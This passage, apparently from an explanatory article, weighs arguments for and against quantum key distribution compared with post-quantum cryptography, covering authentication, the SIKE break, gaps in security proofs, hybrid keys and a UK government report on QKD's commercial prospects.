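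Their argument about authentication is stronger. The NCSC reasons that QKD needs other cryptography to verify who is at each end, so it shouldn't be relied on for substantial security. But an attacker has to break the authentication while Alice and Bob are making the key. Breaking it ten years later wouldn't reveal the key, even with recordings of the exchange. With a post-quantum key exchange, an attacker could store the messages and recover the key once somebody solved the underlying mathematical problem. QKD's advantage covers only the key exchange, not the cipher that later uses the key.

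Renner and Wolf also point out that mathematical assumptions have failed before. An attack on an ordinary single-core computer broke SIKE, an alternative candidate in the US process to standardise post-quantum methods, within months of the 2022 announcement of finalists and alternatives. The European agencies respond that several post-quantum schemes rest on different mathematical problems. They recommend combining these schemes with established methods, which would make a single mathematical discovery less likely to expose everything.

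Renner and Wolf are less convincing when they call the risk profile of QKD protocols "perfectly understood". About six months later, the European agencies complained about incomplete proofs. The 2025 review of security proofs mentioned earlier also found gaps, even in major works on decoy-state BB84, the protocol family that QRate uses.

Some supporters make the more modest case that QKD should be investigated alongside post-quantum methods. *Rigorous Security Proofs for Practical Quantum Key Distribution* (2026), a thesis, gives as a reason that QKD's security doesn't depend on future computing power. The parties can also derive one key from both methods, so that an attacker would have to break both. *Combining Post-Quantum Cryptography and Quantum Key Distribution* (2026), a survey from October, found that only a few QKD testbeds had used post-quantum cryptography in producing the keys.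 It argues that researchers should compare such designs with the combination of classical and post-quantum key exchange already in use, which needs no quantum hardware.

Britain's government also sees commercial value in QKD, although its own security agency won't support the technology for official use. The government commissioned the *Quantum key distribution research report* (2026) from the consultancy Technopolis for its science and technology department, DSIT. The independent study appeared in June with a note that QKD offers near-term opportunities for quantum companies and practical experience for later quantum networks. It outlines three possible futures, in which QKD becomes a key component of hybrid security systems, serves a few high-value point-to-point links, or finds hardly any users.
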